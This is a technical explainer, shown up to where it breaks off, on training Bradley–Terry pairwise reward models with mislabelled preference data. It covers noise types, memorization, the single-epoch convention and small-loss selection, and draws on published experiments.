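# Noisy-Label Learning Methods Applied to Pairwise Reward Models

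## Pairwise reward models and wrong labels

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour, with the score meant to reflect human preference. Developers of language models use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, the reward model learns from their comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Reward models can also score behaviour other than text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on contractors' choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games.

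Some labels in pairwise preference data are wrong. Human annotators get tired, misread an answer or press the wrong key, and the language models that now do much of the labelling also make errors. A reward model trained on these labels can pass the errors on to the system that learns from its scores. Researchers in image classification faced a similar problem earlier and developed several ways to train on mislabelled images. How well their methods work for reward models depends on how the training loss uses each comparison.

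### The Bradley–Terry loss

Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response the annotator chose. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a language model they had fine-tuned to write summaries and added a randomly initialised layer that outputs a single number. The resulting network scores the two responses separately, with the same weights. The reward margin, m, is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

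The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results, turns the margin into the probability that an annotator makes the choice recorded in the label:

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. The margin is the log odds of the choice, which is how *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes it. Only differences between scores affect the probability, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

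Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

Its derivative with respect to the margin is

dL/dm = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m)

Each training step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the model currently assigns to the opposite label. Pairs whose labels the model already predicts confidently therefore hardly change the weights.

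Take a pair in which the model scores the better response at 2.0 and the worse one at 0.5. The label alone decides whether the margin is +1.5 or −1.5:

| Label | m | σ(m) | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Flipped | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The flipped label produces a gradient about four and a half times as large as the correct one, and in the wrong direction. The ratio is exp(|m|), where m is the margin, so it grows as the model improves and reaches nearly 150 at a margin of 5. The loss is also much higher for the flipped label, so a training procedure can look for wrong labels among high-loss examples.

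A few flipped labels do not by themselves ruin the ranking. Suppose a large group of similar pairs has an obvious better response, and a share ε of the labels is flipped. The average loss is lowest when the margin m satisfies σ(m) = 1 − ε. If ε is 20%, that margin is log 4, about 1.4, whereas clean labels would keep pushing it higher. The margin shrinks but keeps its sign as long as ε is below one half. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, cite the general form of this result for classifiers, which is that a sufficiently flexible model is robust to symmetric noise given enough samples. They add that real training sets are finite. A large network can fit individual labels instead of averaging over similar ones, and then a flip does lasting damage to the model's ranking of that pair and perhaps of similar pairs.

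### Expected randomness and mistakes

A flipped label marks the worse response as chosen. Two quite different processes produce such labels, and papers on reward models call both noise.

One source of wrong labels is the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model already contains. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value with a personal bias added and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick the better response is exactly σ of the true difference in value. When two responses are close in value, even a careful annotator can pick the worse one because of these biases.

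Randomness of this kind can flip many labels. Sun and colleagues consider a case where both responses come from the same language model and their values follow a bell curve. About 67.5% of labels name the better response when annotators have moderate skill relative to the spread of values, and about 84% do when the product of skill and spread is ten times larger. In an experiment with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend that the paper had measured on noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. One would hope for this result, because the loss is the right one for such data. If 38% of annotators choose the worse of two close responses, fitting the model to their labels gives a reward gap of about 0.5.

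The other process is mistakes, where the label contradicts what the annotator actually preferred because of a slip, a misreading or a fault in the data processing. The chance of a mistake need not fall as the gap between the two options widens. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this from the beginning. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero even when the difference between two clips is extreme. This assumption caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the margin.

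The Bradley–Terry loss has no place for such errors. If a mistake reverses the label with probability ε, the observed label names the better response with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(m*)

where m* is the true margin. Take m* = 4 and ε = 20%. Careful annotators would choose the better response 98% of the time; the recorded labels do so 79% of the time, and a model fitted to them settles on a margin of 1.3. Pairs with a large true gap lose most of it.

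*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons, simulates a separate teacher for each of the two processes. The stochastic teacher draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry probability. The mistaken teacher starts with the correct answer and reverses it 10% of the time. The learning algorithms tested in the paper did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with either teacher.

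Outside a simulation, nobody can tell from a single label which process produced it. Agreement rates suggest that honest disagreement accounts for a large part of label noise. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on only 73% (±4 points) of a sample of summary comparisons, even though they had defined a good summary by their own judgement. If two people err independently and equally often on every pair, 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time. This assumption is crude because real disagreement is concentrated on hard pairs.

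### Symmetric and instance-dependent noise

Types of label noise also differ in how the error rate varies across examples. Symmetric noise affects every example at the same rate, regardless of its content or true label. Instance-dependent noise has a rate that varies from example to example. Classification also has an intermediate case, class-dependent noise, where the rate depends on the true class. For example, annotators confuse two dog breeds more often than a dog and a lorry.

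Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, describe instance-dependent noise with ρ(x), the probability that the observed rating of a response x differs from the true one. They train on ratings of single responses. For preference pairs, the equivalent is a flip rate ε(x, y₁, y₂), where x is now the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. Pan and colleagues argue that preference data typically has this kind of noise because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. The randomness in the Bradley–Terry model is one example, since its flip rate falls from one half towards zero as the gap between the responses' true rewards grows.

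When noise depends on the instance, a dataset's overall flip rate can hide large differences between types of pair. At 20% overall, some types may have hardly any flipped labels while others have 60%. On the types with 60%, the average loss is lowest when the model ranks the responses the wrong way round, and more data of the same kind will not help. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) deliberately creates noise of this kind. Besides flipping labels at random, it flips pairs according to the length of their responses, which biases the training set towards shorter answers.

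Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that they tried traditional noisy-label learning methods and found them poorly suited to preference modelling, because these methods usually assume that the noise is independent of the instance. They say this in a single sentence and name no method, so it is a reason for caution but not much of a test.

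### Four methods from image classification

Classifiers trained for many epochs (full passes over the training data) on partly wrong labels tend to fit the correct labels first and the wrong ones later. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) takes this pattern from earlier studies of memorization, where a model fits a label only because that example was in the training set. Much work on noisy labels tries to exploit the time between the two stages.

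Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest current loss, on the assumption that they are correctly labelled. In MentorNet, an early version that Jiang and colleagues published in 2018, an additional network selects the examples the classifier learns from.

A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its own errors, a problem called confirmation bias. Han and colleagues proposed co-teaching to address this. It trains two networks together, and in every batch each network updates its weights on the low-loss examples that the other selected.

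Early-learning regularization, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps all the examples and adds a penalty that holds the model close to the predictions it made before it fitted the wrong labels.

Patrini and colleagues used a more statistical method based on the noise transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true label appears in the data as each observed label. They either multiplied the losses by the matrix's inverse or applied the matrix to the model's predictions before comparing them with the labels. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists this kind of loss correction with three other ways of adjusting the loss: weighting examples unequally, mixing the given label with the model's own prediction, and learning the adjustment rule itself.

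### How a comparison differs from a class label

A comparison has only two possible labels, and swapping the two responses swaps the label. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model has this symmetry built in, because exchanging the responses reverses the sign of the margin. Since a wrong label has only one alternative, a method that finds a flipped label can also correct it. This is harder in image classification, where a mislabeled image could belong to any of the remaining classes.

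Heavy noise does more damage when there are only two labels. When wrong labels are spread over many classes, the true class can remain the most common one even if half the labels are wrong. In Han and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, which have ten classes, co-teaching reached 91% test accuracy after training with 50% symmetric noise. With two labels, flipping 50% at random leaves no information about which response is better. *PaTaRM* (2025) retrained Bradley–Terry reward models on randomly flipped labels and found that their performance fell to chance at 50%. Han and colleagues also tested pair flipping, in which every error in a class goes to one particular other class. This is the closest of their settings to pairwise comparison, and they describe it as much harder than symmetric noise.

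Correct comparison labels can also be uncertain. A photograph can clearly show a cat, and Patrini and colleagues rely on this kind of certainty to estimate their matrix. They assume that each class has at least one "perfect" example whose true label has probability one. Under Bradley–Terry, no pair with a finite margin meets this condition. Wang and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. The average margin across ten reward models was 0.0027. The loss on such a pair stays near log 2, or 0.69, whichever response is labeled as better, so a method that treats a moderate or high loss as a sign of error may discard correct labels on close pairs.

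One response may occur in several pairs. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, with each response in three to eight of them. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same remedy. Errors in such data are clustered, since an annotator who ranks the worst of nine responses first flips eight pairs at once. The overlap between pairs could also let a method check one label against others, but not when each response appears in only one comparison, which Sun and colleagues describe as the typical case.

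Training also differs. Han and colleagues started from random weights and trained for 200 epochs. Over the first ten, they gradually raised the share of examples that co-teaching drops. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model and often trains on each pair only once. *RLBFF* (2025), for example, trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because such models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". One epoch is too short for a schedule that needs ten to take full effect, and it is not clear that a single pass contains a separate early stage in which the network has fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

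### Settings and the injected-noise test

Researchers have tried these methods, or close relatives of them, in three settings. The first is the language-model reward model described above. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, but the score of a response is, up to a scale factor, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model. The margin is still a difference between two scores, so a method that needs only the loss of each pair works without changes. The third is preference-based reinforcement learning, where a robot or game-playing agent learns from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues and the benchmark of Lee and colleagues. The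 networks in this setting usually don't start from a language model, and new comparisons arrive while the agent learns.

Experimenters usually test these methods by injecting noise into an existing preference dataset. They flip a known share of the training labels at random, train one model in the standard way and another with the method under study, and measure how often each model scores the better response higher on pairs whose labels they left unchanged. Because they know which labels they flipped, they can also check whether a method finds them.

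Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, offer a typical design. They flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels in three datasets, trained reward models with three billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same source and on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their figures for the standard reward model, without any protection against noise, show how much there is to win back:

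| Training data and test | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, held-out pairs | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF, RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback, RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

A 20% flip rate lowers scores by between one and five points in the first four rows. On Skywork-Reward, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a high-quality, strictly curated dataset, scores fall by more than 14 points at 20% and 23 at 40%. The effect of flipped labels thus depends heavily on the dataset, and a method that greatly improves scores on one dataset may have little room to improve them on another.

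The HH-RLHF labels contain errors even when no flips are added. Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise in the original labels at roughly 20 to 30%. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, independently of the injected noise, flipping 40% at random would bring the true flip rate to 45%, close to the 50% at which the labels carry no information. The held-out pairs would have the same error rate, so a perfect reward model would score 75% on them. A result of 68% would then be better than it first appears, and a two-point difference between methods may reflect errors in the test labels as much as differences between the methods.

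Random flips are probably also easier to detect than human mistakes. They affect both obvious and close pairs, and a competent model gives a flipped label on an obvious pair a conspicuously high loss. Errors concentrated on close pairs don't produce such high losses. Length-dependent flips and labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry simulation are closer to real annotator bias, but most published results on reward models use uniform random flips.

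## Memorized labels and the single-epoch convention

Neural networks can memorize labels that carry no information. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary classifiers on a standard image dataset with random labels. The classifiers reached zero training error but did no better than chance on new pictures. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on a mixture of correct and random labels first learned patterns that many examples share. Their accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before they had fitted most of the random labels.

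If reward models learn in the same order, training should stop after they learn the shared patterns and before they fit the individual mistakes. Developers do usually stop early, after one epoch. They say they stop because validation results get worse with further training, which can happen with or without flipped labels.

### Where the one-epoch convention comes from

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained their reward models for a single epoch. The InstructGPT developers did the same in 2022 with a six-billion-parameter model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that more epochs quickly overfit the model, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also used one epoch in *Llama 2*, because longer training could overfit in their earlier experiments.

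Later papers often adopt the single-epoch rule from earlier ones. *RLBFF* justifies it by citing two papers from 2024. One is probably *Iterative Data Smoothing*, which starts from InstructGPT's observation. To keep the comparison fair, *RLBFF* also trains all its other scalar reward models for one epoch. It trains its generative reward models, which produce their verdicts as text, for three epochs.

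Groups that checked the rule on their own data got mixed results. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used up to 400,000 training pairs and LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third, so the main experiments ran for two. The paper used only one epoch when training all the weights, because that is more prone to overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tried one, two and three epochs on models with seven and eight billion parameters. A second epoch raised accuracy in some configurations, but a third brought no strong benefit in any. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, stopped training when evaluation accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. A few runs continued for five epochs without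 a significant drop in accuracy.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. InstructGPT's objection is based on validation loss, while *A Long Way to Go* reports accuracy. Validation loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, because a model that already ranks its training pairs as labelled can lower its training loss further by enlarging all its scores. Suppose it ranks seven of ten held-out pairs correctly with a margin of +1 and the other three wrongly with a margin of −1. If further training triples every margin, accuracy stays at 70% but the average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.95.

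Extra training can do harm even when accuracy stays stable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (*Iterative Data Smoothing*, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with ones trained by their own method, which gradually replaces the labels with the model's predictions. On a dataset of summary comparisons, the ordinary models' test accuracy did not drop much with repeated epochs. The two kinds of reward model differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the language models trained against them differed significantly in true reward.

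### Repetition within a single pass

A single epoch can train the model on the same response more than once. With rankings of nine responses, as in the InstructGPT data, one epoch over the shuffled comparisons uses each response in up to eight separate updates.

By the eighth pair containing a given response, the model has had seven updates on that text. It can raise or lower the response's score because of an odd phrase or a name, without learning anything that applies to other responses. Labels on earlier pairs can also determine later ones. If a labeller ranked A above B and B above C, the label on A and C follows, and a model that has memorized scores for the three responses will predict it. This is why the InstructGPT reward model overfit in one shuffled pass, and why a shuffled first epoch causes problems similar to those of a second full epoch.

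The InstructGPT developers then grouped the pairs by prompt, which combined a response's eight updates into one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the loss is averaged over each prompt's pairs. Otherwise, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it produces 36 pairs instead of 6. Each InstructGPT batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons.

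### What later epochs do

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, gives the most drastic account of a second epoch. Cohere's reward models tended to memorize heavily, and their performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data again. The developers therefore trained in two stages on different data. The first stage used about four million lower-quality samples for one epoch, with labels from an ensemble of reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. If the ensemble contradicted a human label, the developers moved the pair to the first stage.

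Cohere describes the collapse in one sentence, so its cause is hard to determine. The learning rate is one possible cause. The first stage peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times InstructGPT's rate, and larger steps let a model fit individual examples in fewer passes. Wrong labels may also have contributed, but the report includes no test for them.

Other groups saw a much smaller decline. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models with one billion parameters on two public preference datasets, PRISM and Community. Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. They used LoRA to train only about 2% of the parameters. Earlier studies they cite report that this reduces memorization compared with training the whole model.

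Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why stopping early helps, using an example with a wrong label. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second a thousand times, and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins its single comparison with probability 27%. If it does, no other comparison can counteract the flipped label, because none involves the third response. The training loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises above the first's, and training to convergence drives that gap towards infinity.

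After a single gradient step, however, the first response still ranks highest. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, the step changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. The first response wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with the second, loses the other 269, and loses once to the third. Its total is +461, against +1 for the third response and −462 for the second. A flipped label on a pair compared only once has little influence at first, and it comes to dominate only because training continues after the well-supported comparisons have settled.

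This is the clearest theoretical case for using early stopping to protect against flipped labels, but its setting is very simple. Each response has its own freely adjustable score, whereas a neural network computes all scores with shared weights, so evidence about one response also affects similar ones. One gradient step over the whole dataset is also far less training than one epoch, which usually contains hundreds or thousands of steps.

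### Measuring memorization pair by pair

A falling validation score shows that a model has overfitted, but not to which pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this with counterfactual memorization, a score that compares models trained on a pair with models that never saw it:

CM = (average probability of the recorded label when the pair is in the training data) − (average probability of the recorded label when it is held out)

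They trained 25 models per dataset on different subsets, with each pair included in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They divided the data by user, so each model trained on either all of a person's preferences or none of them. They trained for three epochs, deliberately longer than the models needed.

The figures below are invented to show how the score works.

| Pair | In training data | Held out | CM |
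|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pair, correct label | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Obvious pair, flipped label, memorized | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Obvious pair, flipped label, not memorized | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the second row, models that never saw the pair give the recorded label a probability of only 20%, since it contradicts what they learned from other data. Models that trained on the pair give the label 85%, and the difference of 0.65 is due entirely to that training. The first and third rows have the same low score for opposite reasons, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyse the two averages separately.

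In the real data, models usually gave a pair's label a higher probability if they had trained on that pair, but very high scores were rare. To find out what distinguishes the memorized pairs, the researchers fitted a small network to predict the scores from features of the responses, users and labels. One of the strongest predictors was the user's margin, which is how much better the user considered the chosen response. Labels with a large margin had a much higher probability when the pair was in the training data, but margin was only weakly related to probability when the pair was held out.

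Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal model would predict the easy pairs from general rules and memorize only the difficult ones. These pairs were easy for the user to judge but were often not easy for the held-out models, so the loss on them was still large enough to drive learning. For PRISM, the training loss included a term for the user's margin, which may have produced some of the pattern. But the pattern also appeared in Community, where the models had no direct access to the margin and the researchers had to estimate it from cases in which several users answered the same prompt.

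Many other memorized pairs were exceptions to patterns the models had learned. The models had learned to prefer long, compliant responses, and they memorized pairs in which the user chose a very short answer or a refusal. On PRISM, which contains responses from 21 language models, they learned which language models users generally preferred and memorized pairs in which a less popular one won. On Community, they memorized the preferences of people from a second recruitment wave. These are associations, and the features explained only 39% of the variation in the memorization score on PRISM and 33% on Community. The individual scores are also noisy because each pair had only five held-out models.

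### Do reward models memorize flipped labels in particular?

There are good reasons to expect reward models to memorize flipped labels. A flipped label on an obvious pair produces a much larger gradient than a correct one, and it is an exception to whatever rule the model has learned, like the refusals and one-word answers above. But Verhoeven and colleagues worked with natural labels and added no flips. Their study supports the claim that reward models memorize exceptions, which include both errors and unusual but correct preferences. Someone who chose a one-word answer, for example, may have really preferred it.

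Zhu and colleagues come closer to an experiment with known wrong labels. They treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth and sampled new labels for the HH-RLHF comparisons from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so some labels contradicted the model's own ranking. Reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters all began to overfit after one or two epochs. They tracked the overall test loss and did not separate the fit to the contradictory labels from the fit to the rest, so this too is evidence only of overfitting in general.

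Wang and colleagues studied natural labels that were probably wrong. They ranked pairs by preference strength, the average margin across ten reward models, and found that the bottom 20% significantly hurt performance on the test set. Flipping those labels and retraining improved the results. Suspected errors therefore hurt performance in ordinary training, but this could be because the model memorizes individual pairs or because it learns a wrong pattern that many of them share.

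Experiments with injected flips often look more like averaging than memorization. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped growing shares of the labels in several preference datasets and found that accuracy barely changed until the share reached 30 to 40%, while the predicted probability of the better response drifted towards 50%. The pattern was similar across datasets and model sizes. A model that pools similar pairs would be expected to behave this way, because flips shrink its margins without changing their sign. But in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, flipping 20% of the labels in Skywork-Reward lowered the RewardBench score by more than 14 points.

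*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found the same separation between accuracy and margin on HH-RLHF, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. The average margin halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa, a text encoder, and at 33% for Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. The paper suggests that greater capacity makes a model more robust, but Gemma might instead have become overconfident by fitting individual labels. Under perfect averaging, a flip rate of ε multiplies a pair's margin by at most 1 − 2ε, so margins should halve at 25% or earlier. DeBERTa's result is consistent with this, while Gemma's margins stayed larger than averaging alone would predict. With three training runs and a standard error of about three points, the gap is suggestive at best.

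Evidence on model size is also limited. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of their PRISM experiment using a model with three billion parameters instead of one billion. Memorization increased slightly, while performance on held-out pairs hardly changed. This experiment again used only natural labels.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that repeated epochs need not lead to memorized errors, in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each comparison on seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their loss uses learned cut-points to divide the range of margins into seven intervals. To simulate careless annotation, they replaced a share of the labels with random levels, then trained for five epochs.

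A randomly drawn label reverses the original preference with probability 3/7, because three of the seven levels point the other way, three point in the original direction, and one is a tie. Replacing 50% of the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of those that expressed a preference. The second column below gives this share for each setting. RM-Bench is another public test of reward models.

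| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 50% of the labels replaced, the model still scores far above chance on RewardBench. This is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing half the labels reverses only about one preference in five. Performance also declines steadily as more labels are replaced.

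The training curves are better evidence about memorization than the benchmark scores. Afsharrad and colleagues found that the training fit got worse as the noise increased, whereas a model that memorized its random labels would fit the training data well at any noise level. With entirely random labels, the fit barely improved over five epochs. The same kind of model fitted the original labels readily. After five epochs, it predicted the exact level for 60% of the training pairs but only 30% of the test pairs. Part of that gap must be memorization. Evidently the model memorized details of mostly sensible labels much more easily than random labels, which matches the order of learning that Arpit and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

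Several features of the design limit how far this result extends. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, a fortieth of Cohere's peak rate. A penalty on the cut-points kept the scores from growing without bound, and the Bradley–Terry loss alone does not prevent such growth. The researchers normally kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. If they also did so in the noise test, some benchmark results may come from before the fifth epoch.

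There is solid evidence that reward models can overfit when they train repeatedly on natural data, and reasonable evidence that they memorize exceptions. It is unsettled whether they memorize flipped labels faster or more completely than correct ones, and whether this gets worse with model size. A fairly simple direct test would inject random flips, train models of several sizes for five epochs, and record after each epoch how often each model agrees with the recorded label on the flipped pairs, on unflipped pairs of similar difficulty, and on held-out pairs. The test should also vary the learning rate, since five epochs at a low rate may change a model less than two at a high one.

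### First-pass loss as a held-out measurement

The number of epochs also affects how well a developer can find wrong labels. Training computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights, so on the first pass, a pair's loss comes from a model that has never trained on that pair. This loss works like a validation loss but takes no extra computation. From the second epoch on, the loss also reflects whatever the model memorized about the pair earlier.

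Verhoeven and colleagues' training curves show this change. The loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, and this continued in five runs that they extended to ten epochs. The weights hardly change between the last batch of one epoch and the first batch of the next, but after the first epoch the batches contain pairs the model has already trained on. The size of the first drop is therefore a rough measure of how much the model has memorized on average.

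Memorization can reverse the order in which a noise detector ranks two pairs by loss. Suppose that on the first pass a flipped pair has a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70, while a correctly labelled but close pair has a margin of +0.2 and a loss of 0.60. A rule that discards high-loss examples would discard the flipped pair first. If the first epoch moves the flipped pair's margin to +0.5, its loss on the second pass falls to 0.47. If the close pair's margin hasn't changed, the same rule would now discard the close pair first. Memorization doesn't always go that far, and noisy pairs can keep a higher loss for several epochs, but loss distinguishes noisy pairs from clean ones best before any pair is repeated.

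First-pass loss is closely related to the held-out half of the counterfactual memorization score. The held-out half averages the predictions of five models that never saw the pair, while first-pass loss uses one prediction from one model, so it takes less compute but is noisier. Both can make a correct label look wrong if it goes against a general rule, because such a label also has a high held-out loss.

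The measurement is held out only if the model has not trained on the same material in another form. Shuffling the pairs from a ranking breaks this condition, because a response may already have appeared in seven other pairs. In Community, users picked one response out of four, so each chosen response occurs in three pairs. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch restores the condition. The fine-tuning that often precedes reward-model training can also expose the model to the labels. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, first trained their language model for an epoch to produce the chosen responses. If a label is flipped, this stage teaches the model to imitate the worse response, and a reward model that starts from those weights may assign the wrong label a higher probability than it otherwise would.

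Pairs from different parts of the first epoch are also hard to compare. At the beginning, the reward model scores both responses in a pair about equally, so losses are near 0.69 for correct and flipped pairs alike. A single loss cut-off for the whole epoch would mostly separate early pairs from late ones. One solution is to compare each pair only with others from the same stretch of training. Another is to train one model on each half of the data and use it to score the other half. This requires an extra round of training, but each pair's loss then comes from a finished model that was not trained on it.

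### Choosing the number of epochs

One epoch is a sound default when all the weights are trainable, the learning rate is in the usual range and there are plenty of pairs. InstructGPT, *Llama 2* and *Command A* all support this, and a second epoch doubles the training compute. One epoch is also the natural choice for developers who want to use the training loss to find wrong labels. If more training seems necessary, a developer can add new pairs instead of repeating old ones, as Cohere did with the higher-quality data in its second stage.

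A small dataset is a good reason to train for more than one epoch. The version of HelpSteer2 used by Afsharrad and colleagues has 8,677 training pairs, so five epochs amount to about 43,000 comparisons, roughly a tenth of a single pass over 400,000 pairs. One epoch at their low learning rate might well leave the model undertrained. LoRA is another reason, given the two-epoch results in *Regularizing Hidden States*, although Verhoeven and colleagues also used LoRA and got their best validation results after one epoch. Penalties and stopping rules that delay memorization can also make additional epochs safer.

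In each of these cases, the decision should rest on held-out pairs. The developer can save checkpoints during training and keep the best one, preferably judged by loss as well as accuracy, since the loss reveals overconfidence that accuracy misses. Held-out pairs from the same source will contain wrong labels too, but this matters less than it might seem. If a share ε of them is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a will score

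ε + (1 − 2ε) a

on average. A more accurate model still gets a higher score as long as ε is below one half, so the comparison between epochs remains fair. The differences do shrink. With 25% of the validation labels flipped, a real loss of four points between the first and second epochs shows up as two, and it takes about four times as many held-out pairs to detect it with the same confidence. If the errors are systematic, for instance because annotators favour longer answers, the validation set will reward a model for learning the bias, and no choice of epoch based on it will correct for that.

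## Selecting pairs by small loss

Small-loss selection filters the data during training, on the assumption that flipped labels have a high loss. For each batch, the developer

1. scores both responses in every pair with the current reward model and computes the losses,
2. ranks the pairs by loss,
3. keeps a fixed share with the lowest losses, for example 80%, and
4. updates the weights on those pairs only.

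If there is another epoch, the discarded pairs are considered again and may be selected then. Filtering adds little computation, and the discarded pairs need no backward pass.

The procedure assumes that each batch is a random sample of the data. If the developer sorts the pairs from easy to hard, the last batches are mostly suspicious pairs, and keeping a fixed share of each batch retains most of them. The filter should also start only after the model has learned something, because the earliest losses barely distinguish between pairs.

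### A loss cut-off is a margin cut-off

The Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the margin m rises, so ranking pairs by loss is the same as ranking them by margin in reverse. For any cut-off τ,

log(1 + exp(−m)) < τ exactly when m > −log(exp(τ) − 1)

| Loss cut-off τ | Lowest margin kept | Model's probability for the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1.51 | 82% |
| 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.00 | −0.54 | 37% |
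| 1.61 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 3.00 | −2.95 | 5% |

Any cut-off below log 2, about 0.69, keeps only pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. This is stricter than in image classification, where a classifier with ten classes can give the labelled class a probability of 37% and still rank it first. If a reward model gives the labelled response 37%, it ranks the other response higher.

The pairs that pass the filter also have the smallest gradients. In an invented batch of ten pairs with margins of 3.0, 2.2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, −0.1, −0.6 and −1.9, keeping 70% removes the three pairs with negative margins, which account for 58% of the total gradient size, measured with respect to the margins. Removing them prevents most of the harm in the batch if their labels are wrong, but discards most of what the model could have learned if the labels are right.

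### Correct labels that look flipped

A high loss shows that the model and the label disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose the model scores one response 1.0 higher than the other, but the label marks the other as preferred. The margin is −1.0 and the loss is 1.31, whether the label is flipped or the model's ranking is wrong.

This affects two kinds of correctly labelled pairs. On difficult pairs, the model has not yet learned what makes one response better, for instance when a fluent solution contains an error and a clumsy one doesn't. On close pairs, a small error in the scores can reverse the ranking. If the true margin is 0.2 and the model's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of the estimates are negative.

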